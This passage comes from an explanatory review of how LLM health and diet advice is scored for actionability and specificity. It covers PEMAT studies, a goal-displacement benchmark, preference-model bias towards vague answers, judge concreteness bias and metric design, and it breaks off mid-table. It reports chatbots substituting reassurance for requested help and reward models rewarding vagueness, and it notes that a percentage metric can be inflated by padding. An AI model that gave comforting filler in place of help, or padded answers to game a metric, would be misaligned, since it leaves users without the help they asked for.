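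Most of these researchers measure actionability with the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), a checklist for leaflets and other patient information. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models and child mortality*, describe the version for printed materials, which has 17 items on understandability and 7 on actionability. The rater agrees or disagrees with each item, or marks it as not applicable. Each of the two scores is a percentage:

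Score = 100 × items the rater agrees with / items that apply

Khoury, Rokhshad and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of a New Autonomous AI Agent Versus Frontier LLMs*, treat 70% as the minimum for acceptable material.

Four of the actionability items ask whether the material:

- clearly states something the reader can do
- addresses the reader directly
- breaks the action into manageable steps
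- provides a practical tool, such as a checklist, where one would help.

The other three concern calculations, charts and pictures.

The quality scores come from different tools. DISCERN, which is meant for information about treatments, has 16 items scored from 1 to 5, for a total of 16 to 80. Texts score higher if they have clear aims, name their sources and describe the options fairly. The Global Quality Score is a single rating from 1 to 5 of how good and useful the information is overall. A rater can give a text the top score without checking whether it gives the patient anything to do.

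### Good marks with little to act on

The clearest example is *Challenges of using generative AI for patient education in chronic heart failure* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which put 20 questions to five Chinese chatbots in December 2025. The 100 answers had a median Global Quality Score of 5 out of 5 but a median actionability of 20%. ByteDance's Doubao tied for the best quality score but had the worst actionability, at 0%.

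The quality score barely correlated with most other measures (between −0.15 and 0.15). This is partly a ceiling effect, because nearly every answer scored a 4 or a 5. Still, someone who chose a chatbot by its quality score could easily have picked the one that gave patients the least actionable advice.

Al-Khanaty, Santucci and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme result, in *Quality and Usability of Prostate Cancer Information Generated by Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*. They put ten questions to ChatGPT 5.2, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity. The answers had a median understandability of 91.7% and a median actionability of 0%. The median DISCERN score was 56.5 out of 80, which they call moderate, although it falls in the "good" band that Khoury and colleagues use.

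The actionability score of 0% is less reliable than it looks. The published medians match a set of only ten scores, as if each of the two urologists had given each chatbot a single score for all its answers. Eight of the ten actionability scores were 0% and two were 20%. The 20% scores went to Copilot and Perplexity, and in both cases the other urologist gave 0%, so the urologists disagreed about whether these chatbots had told the patient to do anything.

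Cherif, Alagna and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast for peripheral artery disease, which restricts blood flow to the legs. In *A Comparison of a Customized Peripheral Artery Disease (PAD)-Specific Generative AI Chatbot*, they compared three public chatbots with VERA, which they had built for these patients. All four scored 100% for understandability, and specialists rated most answers as completely accurate. Average actionability was 20% for ChatGPT, 35% for VERA, 40% for Claude and 45% for Gemini. VERA wrote the simplest prose, so plain language was evidently not enough to make answers actionable.

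The pattern also appears outside English. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Their Responses to Most Searched Spanish Cancer Questions* (Cheng, Anampa and colleagues, 2025) collected 90 answers to common Spanish searches about breast, prostate and colon cancer. Two native Spanish-speaking oncologists gave them an average of 3.5 out of 5 for quality and 35.6% for actionability. The answers date from March 2024 and come from much older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.

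Yang and colleagues tested models from later that year on 25 searches about the main causes of death in young children. Four paediatricians gave the answers a median of 4 out of 5 for accuracy and 0% for actionability. The median DISCERN score was 34 out of 80, below the band that Khoury and colleagues call "fair", so whether these accurate answers were also "good quality" depends on the tool used to rate them.

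### Studies in which chatbots did well

The newest of these studies, from August 2026, found much better results. In *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked the three chatbots 20 questions about pulmonary contusion, a bruised lung. Median actionability was 80% for both ChatGPT and DeepSeek and 58.5% for Doubao. Quality was also high, with median Global Quality Scores of 4.5 for ChatGPT and 4 for the other two.

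One physician gave the final scores, after replacing a colleague who had used the wrong scale on another tool. A second physician's actionability scores agreed well with them. But some actionable answers had problems. The physicians found at least one problem, such as an omission or an invented fact, in 9 of ChatGPT's 20 answers, 9 of DeepSeek's and 18 of Doubao's.

Khoury and colleagues asked five systems for one-page information sheets on 20 mouth conditions in children. Every system passed the 70% mark for actionability, with averages ranging from 74% to 89%. Claude had the best Global Quality Score (4.25) but the worst actionability. Doximity, a tool for clinicians, had the worst quality score (3.20) but an actionability of 88.5%.

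These numbers call for caution. The three raters agreed poorly on quality, and some of the authors had ties to the developer of one of the systems, although the raters did not. The lowest, middle and highest actionability scores for each system are all multiples of five, such as 85% and 90%. A single rater couldn't get either of those figures from seven or fewer yes/no items, so the researchers must have averaged, rounded or estimated the scores, but they don't explain how.

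The highest scores were for advice about food. Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan (2026), in *Patient Facing AI Chatbots in Digital Orthodontic Education*, asked 40 questions in Turkish about eating and drinking with braces or clear aligners. The paid version of ChatGPT averaged 99.6% for actionability, the free version 77.9%, free Gemini 71.3% and paid Gemini 65.8%. The two authors rated the answers themselves, though they did not know which chatbot had written each one.

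The study's definition of a perfect Global Quality Score includes being actionable, so the two measures should rise and fall together. Paid ChatGPT led on both, but the order was reversed among the other three, with paid Gemini scoring best on quality and worst on actionability. Most of those differences were small enough to be due to chance.

| Subject | Quality or accuracy | Understandability | Actionability |
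|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 5 out of 5 | 69% | 20% |
| Prostate cancer | 56.5 out of 80 | 92% | 0% |
| Peripheral artery disease | Mostly 4 out of 4 | 100% | 20–45% |
| Cancer, in Spanish | 3.5 out of 5 | Not measured | 36% |
| Causes of child death | 4 out of 5 | 77% | 0% |
| Pulmonary contusion | 4–4.5 out of 5 | 73–84% | 58.5–80% |
| Children's mouth conditions | 3.2–4.3 out of 5 | 81–95% | 74–89% |
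| Eating with braces | 3.8–4.9 out of 5 | 96–100% | 66–99.6% |

Ranges show the lowest and highest chatbot. The figures mix averages and medians, so small differences between rows mean little.

### Why the scores differ so much

Many of the questions did not call for advice. The child health searches included the date of World Prematurity Day and the diagnostic code for prematurity, neither of which gives a parent anything to do. The prostate questions included "What is the prostate and what does it do?", and Cherif and colleagues suggest that their requests for explanations may have lowered the scores.

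The heart failure study has the best evidence for this, because the same raters scored the same chatbots on two kinds of question. Median actionability was 10% for basic questions about the disease and 40% for questions about daily management. Even the daily management questions read like exam questions. One asked which component of the diet heart failure patients most need to restrict, and "sodium" would be a complete answer. The questions about braces, by contrast, concerned things patients do every day.

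But the type of question can't explain everything. Xu and colleagues also asked for many explanations, such as why breathing can get worse after a chest injury, and two of the chatbots they tested still reached 80%.

The choice of model also matters, but paid versions aren't reliably better. Paid ChatGPT scored more than 20 percentage points higher than free ChatGPT on identical questions about braces, but in the Spanish study the paid version averaged 22.7% and the free version 44.0%.

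DeepSeek's median score rose from about 27% in the heart failure study to 80% in the lung study eight months later, and Doubao's rose from 0% to 58.5%. The questions and raters also changed between the studies, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from better models. Low scores weren't limited to old models, since ChatGPT 5.2 was among the chatbots that scored 0% on prostate cancer.

The least obvious explanation is that PEMAT's scoring leaves out items that raters decide don't apply. The detailed advice Ruth got about switching to lentil soup meets three items because it states an action, addresses her directly and gives steps. It has no checklist, picture, chart or calculation, so raters have to decide whether the items for those apply.

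| Items the rater counts | Ruth's soup advice |
|---|---|
| Action, direct address and steps | 3/3 = 100% |
| The same, plus tools and pictures | 3/5 = 60% |
| All seven | 3/7 = 43% |

The same advice can get a perfect score or fail. If it scored 60%, it would miss the usual pass mark but meet the 60% threshold that Wang and colleagues mention as another common choice.

The published scores suggest that researchers counted different numbers of items. Scores in the heart failure study are mostly multiples of 20%, which suggests that raters counted five items. Scores of 43% and 71% in the lung study correspond to three and five items out of seven. In the study of braces, scores such as 33.3% suggest that raters often counted only three. Counting so few items may have contributed to the very high scores in that study, although the papers don't list the items counted for each answer.

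Al-Khanaty and colleagues acknowledge that PEMAT was made for printed leaflets and may not suit a chatbot's reply. Yang and colleagues converted every answer to plain text before grading it, which ruled out pictures. Items about pictures can explain why a good answer might stop at 60%, but not why one would score 0%, because one clear instruction, such as "ask your doctor for a blood test", should earn at least one point.

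### Why a low PEMAT score does not prove that advice is generic

An answer can be specific and still score low on PEMAT. "Eat grilled salmon" gets full credit under the Actionability Rate. On PEMAT, it would get credit for stating an action and addressing the reader, but not for steps, tools or pictures, so it would score 40% if five items applied.

Generic advice can also score well on actionability. Suppose a chatbot tells Ruth to put vegetables on her plate first at dinner, fill half the plate with them, add the rest of the meal and then tick a box on a weekly chart, which it provides. The advice states an action, addresses her, gives steps and supplies a tool, so it meets four of five items and scores 80%. A strict rater would still call it generic because it never names a vegetable.

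A third possibility, which accounts for many of the low scores, is that the answer contains no recommendations. For example, an explanation of what the prostate does gets 0% on PEMAT. It has no Actionability Rate, because the share of its recommendations that are generic would be zero divided by zero, and for the same reason it can't be an example of passive quality.

These studies therefore support a broader point than Wu and colleagues made about diet plans. Quality scores can be high when patients have little to act on, whatever the reason. To find out how often generic advice is the reason, researchers would have to exclude answers with no recommendations and count the generic ones among the rest.

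Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan's study of braces comes closest to this pattern. It reports that weaker answers called a food or drink "generally acceptable" without saying how often or in what way to have it. Free ChatGPT averaged only 44% on sticky and chewy foods, where such details determine whether a bracket comes off. Two of its eight answers in that category were potentially harmful. The vague wording was easy to understand, and the raters marked it down only because they were looking for conditions and warnings.

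### Trustworthy answers about wearable data

It can also be unclear what users want when they ask about their own data. In *A Task-Oriented Multi-Agent Framework for Complex Wearable Health Analysis*, Yang (2026) presents a team of agents that answers questions about records from devices such as fitness trackers. One agent looks up data, another analyses it and a third gives advice. Yang tested the system on a month of records for 10,000 invented users.

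The team's answers scored higher than the comparison answers for trustworthiness and transparency, but not consistently higher for actionability, so better evidence did not always lead to better advice. The actionability result matters only for questions that ask for advice. Someone who asks how long they slept last week wants a number, and we would learn little about the system from a low actionability score for that answer.

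### When reassurance replaces help

The Goal Displacement Benchmark avoids much of this difficulty because what each user wants is written down before anyone grades the answer. For *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) wrote 230 scenarios in nine main domains, including health, money, law, work and parenting. They gave the scenarios to 18 models and scored the 4,134 usable answers by hand.

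Goal displacement occurs when comforting words replace the help the user asked for. In one example, a frightened person who has lost their job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. A useful answer might acknowledge the fear, then tell them to apply for unemployment benefits that day and work out their monthly spending. A displaced answer tells them to take time to process the news and assures them that they are not alone.

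To tell the two apart, raters use a deletion test. They imagine the answer without its purely supportive sentences and judge what remains:

- **0 or 1:** a complete, usable answer remains.
- **2:** the remaining answer is noticeably thin.
- **3:** almost nothing useful remains.

An answer counts as displaced if the two raters' scores average at least 2. The test doesn't penalise warmth, because a kind answer with good advice still contains the advice once the kind sentences are removed.

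The main results cover 130 scenarios in which the user faces a practical obstacle, such as a missed deadline or a lack of money. Half of these users are also distressed. The share of displaced answers ranged from 0% for five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to 37.7% for Llama 3 8B, a small model that anyone can download.

Stronger models generally failed less. Among the 15 models with a public rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the correlation between rating and displacement was −0.71. GPT-4o was an exception, with a high rating but 17.0% of answers displaced. Its successor, GPT-5.4, had none. The displacement rate was 32.3% for GPT-4o mini, the model behind NutriOrion, and 2.3% for GPT-5.4 mini.

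This seems hard to reconcile with ChatGPT 5.2's 0% for actionability on prostate cancer. The difference is again most likely due to the questions asked. Everyone in these 130 scenarios has a practical goal, which makes a capable model more likely to suggest something to do.

The percentages don't show how often displacement happens in ordinary conversations, because Ariel and Laban kept only scenarios that seemed likely to draw a displaced answer from at least one leading model. They also scored the answers themselves, although two outside raters who graded a sample of 191 agreed closely with them (weighted κ, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.82). Language-model judges agreed much less with the outside raters (0.49), so developers can't yet safely automate this test.

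The benchmark also shows that more advice is not always better. In another 35 scenarios, the user is upset and wants only sympathy. Mistral 7B offered unwanted problem-solving in 41.9% of those it answered, and DeepSeek-V3, which had no displaced answers in the main test, did so in 22.9%. A metric that rewarded every concrete step would have credited these answers.

Displacement and generic advice overlap but are not the same. If a chatbot told Ruth that small changes add up and that she should be proud of herself for asking, the deletion test would leave almost nothing. That answer is displaced, and it also doesn't help her decide what to eat for lunch. "Eat more vegetables and less salt" contains no reassurance to delete, so raters would probably not call it displaced, even though it is just as hard to use when shopping.

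Specific advice can also be bad and still pass the test. In one worked example, a user with $12,000 of credit card debt at 24% interest asks which cryptocurrencies to buy. The sample answer names some coins and plays down the debt. It gets only 1 out of 3 for displacement, because most of it is information.

A separate scale in the benchmark, Goal Fidelity, comes closer to detecting generic advice. It measures, from 0 to 3, how much an answer would help the user reach their goal. An answer that only advises consulting a professional scores 1, except in emergencies, where telling the user to call an ambulance can be the right advice and scores 3.

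## Why do models give generic advice, and what makes them specific?

Models give generic advice partly because of how developers train them and set them up, and partly because people ask open questions and leave out facts about themselves. The evidence is strongest for the set-up. In the NutriOrion study, the same small model named a specific food in anywhere from a fifth to nearly all of its recommendations, depending on how the researchers organised its work. The evidence that training makes models vague is weaker, because it comes from models that grade answers rather than give advice.

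### Do preference models reward vague answers?

In training, a preference model usually gives each answer a score. Under the usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that answer 1 is better than answer 2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred, and a lead of 2 raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to about 88%. If vague answers get higher scores, training will push the language model towards them, whether or not its users like them.

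In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differed mainly in vagueness. GPT-4o first rewrote an answer to cover more aspects of the topic in less detail, then rewrote that version to go deeper into one aspect at about the same length. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other because the original answer might have differed from a rewrite in other ways too.

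They calculated two rates for each preference model:

Skew = pairs in which the model prefers the vague answer / all pairs

Miscalibration = pairs in which the model and most people prefer different answers / all pairs

Suppose a model prefers the vague answer in 60 of 100 pairs and people prefer it in 20. The skew is 60%. Miscalibration is 40% if the model's 60 pairs include all 20 of the people's, and 80% if they include none of them.

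Four preference models built for training favoured the vague answer in about 61% of pairs. Their miscalibration was above 50%, so choosing at random would have matched people's choices at least as well. Three commercial models used as LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also favoured vague answers more often than people did.

The 100 questions used to test for vagueness were scientific, and none of this work involved health advice. Seventy-eight of the questions came from a collection about research on language technology, and the researchers added 22 similar ones. They chose scientific questions because these call for detail, so a preference for vague answers is clearly a fault. Because the questions required expertise, three of the researchers supplied the human preferences themselves. The three mostly agreed with one another, but they knew what the test was for.

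The vague rewrites were broad overviews that mentioned many things, whereas vague diet advice can be a single tip like "eat more vegetables." A preference model might favour an overview because it looks thorough, which wouldn't help a short generic tip. Formatting may also have affected the results, since in the paper's main example the vague answer reads like a list of headed points and the specific one is ordinary prose. In a separate test of structure, the models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time.

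Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may attract fewer penalties in training data because they are harder to prove wrong. This is plausible but conjectural, and their own figures give it little support. In 2,500 pairs from the training data, the relationship between vagueness and human choices was about the same as in the rewritten pairs, where people tended to choose the specific answer. The models' preference for vague answers therefore doesn't seem to come from human preferences, and its source is unclear.

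It is also unclear how much a grader's preferences affect a chatbot's advice. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a chatbot with these preference models to see whether it became vaguer. Other known rating biases don't obviously favour vagueness. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarises evidence that answers get higher ratings when they are longer, more assertive or more inclined to agree with the user. Preference training can even make answers more useful. In Ariel and Laban's benchmark, it cut goal displacement from 52.3% to 13.8% in OLMo-2, an openly available model.

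*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) measured surprisal, which is higher for text that a model assigns a lower probability. Larger models showed lower surprisal for false specific statements than for true generic ones, while smaller models tended to favour the generic ones. The paper suggests one possible explanation, which is that online text, such as encyclopaedias and news, is usually specific. Completing a factual statement differs from giving advice, but the result weakens the argument that models naturally become vaguer as they grow.

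### When judges prefer concrete answers

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, describe concreteness bias, which looks like the opposite problem. It is a tendency to trust an answer more because it contains specific details, such as numbers, citations or technical terms. They tested for it with 14 pairs of answers in which the wrong answer was more concrete, and showed each pair to the judges in both orders.

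GPT-4o chose the right answer 92.9% of the time, GPT-3.5 60.7%, and PandaLM, a model made for judging, only 14.3%. Two of the four existing reward models, which are preference models that score one answer at a time, made no mistakes. There were so few pairs that each one is worth about 7 percentage points, so small differences mean little.

Both findings can be true because the tests differ. Park and colleagues made the concrete answer wrong, so a good judge had to reject it despite its detail. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not try to make either answer wrong, and their vague answer was broader. A judge that rewards whatever looks expert could fail both tests, by choosing the precise but wrong answer in the first and a broad answer with little substance in the second.

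Researchers could check this by writing four correct versions of each answer, with broad or narrow coverage and with or without details. If judges rewarded breadth and detail separately, that would explain both results.

The two studies may also be connected more directly. Park and colleagues created 8,504 training pairs to counteract judges' biases. In many of these pairs, the worse answer had the more attractive style. They warn that such data can introduce the opposite bias. The four reward models in the vagueness study were trained on a collection that included these pairs, so they may have learned to penalise details too heavily. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because judges from three different companies also favoured vague answers.

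For a patient like Ruth, concreteness bias could be the more dangerous of the two. A judge might prefer advice to eat a cup of spinach a day, with its exact potassium content, to a plain reminder to keep her vitamin K intake steady.

### Retraining the preference models

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the vagueness bias with counterfactual data augmentation, adding training examples that change one chosen feature. They took pairs from the original training data in which neither answer was vague and had GPT-4o make only the losing answer vague.

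Suppose people had preferred the lentil soup recommendation for Ruth over a recommendation for a saltier soup. The new pair would keep the lentil soup recommendation as the winner and rewrite the loser as something like "choose healthier lunches".

After further training on 1,000 such pairs, vagueness miscalibration fell by 22.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 36. Skew fell by about 30 points. Average scores on RewardBench, a general test of whether preference models pick the better answer, hardly changed. The models still disagreed with people on more than a quarter of the pairs, but they now did clearly better than chance.

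The researchers also trained the models against vagueness, jargon and excessive length at the same time. This reduced vagueness miscalibration by 17.9 points and lowered RewardBench scores by about 0.9%.

The remedy takes few resources and shows that developers can correct much of this bias without retraining the models from scratch. But GPT-4o wrote the vague answers for both the training and the test, so the models may have learned partly to recognise its style. The vague answer is also marked as the worse one in every new pair, which could teach a model to score general advice lower even when nobody knows enough about the user to be specific. Nobody has yet shown that a chatbot trained with the corrected models would name more foods.

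### Is it the model or the workflow?

In the NutriOrion study, Wu and colleagues tested the advice itself by removing parts of their system while keeping the same model, GPT-4o mini, and the same tools. They set the temperature to 0, which makes the model's output as predictable as possible.

In one version, they replaced the specialist roles with identical "Clinical Nutritionist" agents but kept the order of work. The Actionability Rate fell from 97.8% to 85.6%. In the other, they kept the ten specialists but replaced the fixed workflow with a manager agent instructed to coordinate them as it saw fit. The rate fell to 24.2%. Removing the workflow lowered the rate by about 74 points, six times as much as replacing the specialist roles.

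The model stayed the same, so a lack of knowledge about food can't explain the drop. The workflow controls which agent sees which information, makes the specialist dietitians wait for the medical findings, ranks the patient's problems and passes everything to an agent that writes the plan. Wu and colleagues removed all of these parts together, so their results don't show which one makes the advice specific.

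The round table and the ensemble also ran on GPT-4o mini, and their advice was mostly generic too. The ensemble's voting may favour generic advice, because if one agent suggests salmon, another trout and a third sardines, the only recommendation with a majority is "oily fish".

A stronger model can do well without a team, as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did. Qwen and Llama were far less specific with the same set-up, so changing the model can make almost as much difference as changing the workflow.

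| Model | Single ReAct agent | Full NutriOrion workflow |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Not tested | 97.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.2% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 20.8% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.1% | Not tested |

No model was tested both as a single agent and in a team. A single GPT-4o mini agent might have scored 20% or 90%, so we can't tell how much a team of ten adds. We also can't tell whether the workflow would have raised Qwen's and Llama's low scores.

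Revision may help too. The Self-Refine systems, which criticised and rewrote their own drafts, were specific more often than the ReAct agents on both open models, at 43.4% compared with 18.1% for Llama and 32.9% compared with 20.8% for Qwen. Both kinds of system had the same tools, so revising the draft may have been enough to replace some food categories with specific foods.

### Can a format force a model to name a food?

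NutriOrion's recommendations follow a set format of an action, a food and a reason, so each one has to name a food. Two of the three possible actions, "continue" and "replace", refer to something the patient already eats, so the model can often copy a name from the patient's 24-hour food record.

But a model can still write "vegetables" in the blank. The Qwen and Llama ReAct agents followed the format, and about 80% of their recommendations were still generic. The version of NutriOrion without specialist roles did not follow it, yet 85.6% of its recommendations were specific. So in this study, the format was neither sufficient nor necessary for specific advice.

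The format may still have helped NutriOrion, but Wu and colleagues never ran the full system without it, so its separate effect is unknown. To guarantee specific foods, a developer would need software that checks the food field and sends back any entry that names only a category.

A form also encourages a model to leave out anything the form has no field for. NutriOrion's form has no field for amounts or recipes. Two dietitians who reviewed 30 NutriOrion plans rated their overall quality at only 3.87 out of 5 on average, and commented on a lack of practical guidance on preparing meals.

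### Asking for a menu

A request can prompt a model to be specific in the same way as a form, because a lunch menu has to name foods, not just recommend "a balanced diet". In *Bridging Gaps in Cancer Care*, Logan, Sadhu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 for a meal plan and grocery list for a breast cancer patient. Although both models are now very old, they produced both a plan and a list for all 31 versions of the prompt.

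The plans changed with the patient's budget and preferred cuisine, but not noticeably with her age, cancer stage or other illnesses. Asking for a menu made the advice specific but not fully personalised.

For *An Analysis of the Nutritional Value of Diets*, Dobrowolski (2026) made a much bigger request in May 2026. He asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, in Polish, for a 35-day menu that included the weight of each product. With three calorie targets per chatbot, this produced 315 days of menus.

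Some of the first answers were incomplete, such as menus for five days instead of five weeks, or two weeks of meals followed by a suggestion to mix and match. Copilot needed no follow-up requests, but ChatGPT and Gemini both needed a second request for the weights that the original prompt had asked for. ChatGPT also had to clarify what was in some dishes. Some chatbots may therefore give generic advice on a long task that they would avoid on a short one.

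Dobrowolski analysed the menus only after filling these gaps, so we can't tell from the study how generic the first answers were. It does show that recent chatbots can plan weeks of meals with named foods and amounts if the user insists.

The finished menus typically fell 284 to 546 kcal a day short, depending on the chatbot and the calorie target. In *Compliance of large language model generated meal plans with polish dietary recommendations*, Dobrowolski (2026) compared the same menus with nine recommendations, and the median day met five to seven of them. None of ChatGPT's daily menus included wholegrain products at every meal. Nobody could have found these faults in advice to "eat a balanced diet with plenty of wholegrains", which would have agreed fully with the guidelines.

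### Missing facts about the person

Few people write requests as detailed as Dobrowolski's. If Ruth asks only how to eat better, a chatbot can't know about the soup or the warfarin. It could ask her, but *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely asked questions by default. In 112 conversations in which people asked it about their own health, 90.1% of its first replies contained no questions.

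The Google researchers also built a version that asks for relevant details. In a trial with 130 people, participants found it more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference about which version to use in future. The new version also had a different screen layout, with its questions in one column and its best answer so far in another, so the questions may not fully explain the higher ratings.

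The layout probably mattered. In an earlier round, a version of the chatbot put its questions inside longer answers, and only one of ten participants replied to them directly. One participant thought the questions were rhetorical. Another, who had asked about osteoporosis, gave her age and sex and told the chatbot to "be more specific for what I need to do".

A medical record can supply the missing facts without the model having to ask for them. In *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*, Sayres, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.0 Flash the same health questions with no record, with a short summary of the person's demographics, conditions and medication, and with full clinical notes averaging more than 10,000 words. Clinicians rated a subset of 95 for actionability on a scale from −1 to 1.

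| Information about the person | Clinicians | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Short summary | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Full notes | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The clinicians judged that the short summary produced all of the improvement and the full notes added nothing. For Ruth, that suggests a line about her blood pressure and warfarin might produce most of the improvement. The LLM judge's ratings also showed a gain from the summary, but it was about three times as large.

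The model's instructions also differed between conditions, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the record. The raters always saw the full record, even when the model had not, so they could spot what a generic answer missed. Without the record, they might have rated the generic answers higher, which is how passive quality goes unnoticed.

More facts can also make advice too narrow. When one person asked how to treat skin redness, the model's answer covered only explanations that fitted the summary. Clinicians called the answer potentially harmful because it left out other causes and did not clearly advise the person to see a doctor.

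Company rules against tailored medical advice could also cause generic answers. None of these studies compared a model with and without such a rule, so they can't show how much difference one makes. A blanket ban can't have been the obstacle in the NutriOrion study, because GPT-4o mini named foods for stroke patients once it had a fixed workflow.

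## How can a metric separate specific from generic recommendations?

The simplest metric checks whether each recommendation names an identifiable item. It classifies "more vegetables" as generic, but it also gives full credit to names that are incomplete, harmful or invented. Other metrics add conditions, and the choice of conditions can change which advice scores best. Researchers first found that generic answers could score well when they studied chatbots built for small talk, several years before the problem was called passive quality.

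### The chatbot that only said "I don't know"

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) introduced Meena, a Google chatbot for open-ended conversation, in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. To compare it with other chatbots, they collected 1,477 short conversations and asked crowd workers whether each chatbot's next reply made sense.

They suspected that this question alone would reward vague replies. To show this, they built GenericBot, which answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". The workers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a real chatbot from Microsoft.

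The researchers therefore added a second question, which was whether a sensible reply was also specific to the conversation. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other conversations. A reply about Roger Federer is specific. Replies that make no sense automatically count as not specific. The final score is the average of the two percentages:

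| Chatbot | Sensible | Specific | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenericBot | 70% | 0% | 35% |
| DialoGPT | 62% | 39% | 51% |

Adding the question about specificity reversed the ranking, but GenericBot still scored 35% with generic replies. It would have scored zero on specificity alone. The specificity score already covers both requirements, because a reply must make sense to count as specific.

A perfect score isn't a realistic target for conversation. People chatting with each other made sense 97% of the time and averaged 86% across sensibleness and specificity, so about 75% of what they said was specific. But Ruth has asked what to change, so a generic reply like "that's nice" wouldn't help her.

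The crowd workers often disagreed about specificity. They gave the same answer 66% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30, compared with 76% and 0.42 for sensibleness. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it works with any number of raters.

Adiwardana and colleagues considered this reasonable for subjective questions, since they only used totals over many replies. That is fair when the gap is as large as 39% to 0%, because random errors mostly cancel out over 1,477 replies. But a developer could not use totals to judge whether one particular recommendation was specific, and totals would not remove an error that most of the workers made in the same direction.

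*Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* (Khayrallah and Sedoc, 2020) tests for stock replies without raters. For each prompt in the training data, its measure, Relative Utterance Quantity, compares the probability the model assigns to "I don't know" with the probability it assigns to the real reply, adjusting for length.

The basic chatbot gave "I don't know" a higher probability than the real reply for 71.5% of prompts, even though it had seen the real replies in training. Filtering generic replies out of the training data reduced this to 62.1%. Better training settings, without the filter, reduced it to 4.7%. But people rated the improved chatbot's replies only slightly more interesting, at 2.7 out of 5 compared with 2.6 before.

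A developer could use the same method to compare "eat a balanced diet" with what a dietitian told a patient. But the developer has to choose the stock phrase in advance, and a model that avoids that phrase might write "choose nutritious foods" instead.

### What to count and how to score it

Newer metrics differ in the unit they count and in the rule for giving credit.

| Metric | Unit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
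| Actionability Rate | One recommendation | Credit for naming a specific food |
| Meena's specificity question | One whole reply | Credit for being specific, but only if the reply makes sense |
| Decision Quality | One action, averaged over the answer | Weighted sum of validity, specificity and correctness |

The unit of scoring matters because one specific detail can make a mostly generic reply seem specific. If a chatbot recommends grilled salmon to Ruth along with nine generic tips, its Actionability Rate is 10%. Someone judging the whole reply at once might remember the salmon and call the reply specific.

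Smaller units avoid this but are harder to count consistently. When two dietitians counted the safety problems in NutriOrion's plans, they agreed on the number only 8% of the time. One counted salt and soy sauce as two problems, while the other counted the salty dish as one. Raters who count recommendations could easily disagree in the same way.

Developers can also raise a percentage by padding the answer. Suppose two of a plan's ten recommendations are specific, so its Actionability Rate is 20%. Adding the names of ten fruits would raise the rate to 12/20, or 60%, even though all eight generic recommendations remain.

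The Decision Quality score comes from computer operations. Drammeh (2025), in *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response*, tested advice on a login service that had started to fail after an update. The correct response was to return to the previous version, v2.3.0, and check the database connections. The formula is:

Decision Quality = (0.40 × validity) + (0.30 × specificity) + (0.30 × correctness)

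Validity is the share of actions that are technically possible. Software scores specificity by searching each action for text patterns. A version number or an exact command earns 1, the name of a service earns 0.67, a general category earns 0.33 and a vague instruction such as "check logs" earns 0. Correctness depends on how many words from the known solution appear in the action.

Drammeh compared two ways of using TinyLlama, a very small language model. Answers scored 0.403 on average when a single request asked for a diagnosis, a remedy and a risk assessment, and 0.692 when each task had its own request. Drammeh counts any answer that scores above 0.5 as actionable, a threshold met by 1.7% of answers with the single request and 100% with separate requests.

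Every answer got full marks for validity, which contributed 0.400 to the lower score. The two set-ups differed much more on specificity, at 0.007 and 0.557, than in total score. The lower-scoring set-up gave vague advice that solved nothing, yet its total was 58% of the better set-up's.

A worse problem is that the pattern matching can score a wrong fix as highly as the right one. The action "rollback auth-service to v2.3.0" is the right fix for the login service. It contains four of the nine words in the known solution, so it scores 0.50 for correctness and 0.85 in total. "Rollback payment-service to v2.3.0" changes the wrong service, but it contains three of the nine words, which is in the same correctness band, so it would also score 0.85.

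Human raters would probably have caught this, but nobody compared the automatic scores with human judgements. Drammeh planned to have 10 to 15 engineers rate 50 of the answers. The results come from a single scenario, and the three-request set-up got the same score in all 116 of its trials, so repeating the test added little evidence. The instructions for the three-request set-up also asked for version numbers, which the scoring software rewards, while the single request asked only for commands.

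### Five recommendations, three results

The three rules can give different results for the same advice. The table below shows their results for five recommendations for Ruth. In the first two columns, "specific" means the advice names a food. Under the gate, the rule from the Meena study, the advice must also suit Ruth.

For the composite, a recommendation earns 1 for specificity if it names a food and an amount, 0.67 if it names only a food, and 0.33 if it names only a category. All five recommendations get full marks for validity because Ruth could attempt any of them. The correctness marks are rough judgements of how much each one would reduce her sodium without interfering with her warfarin.

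| Recommendation | Actionability Rate | Gate | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
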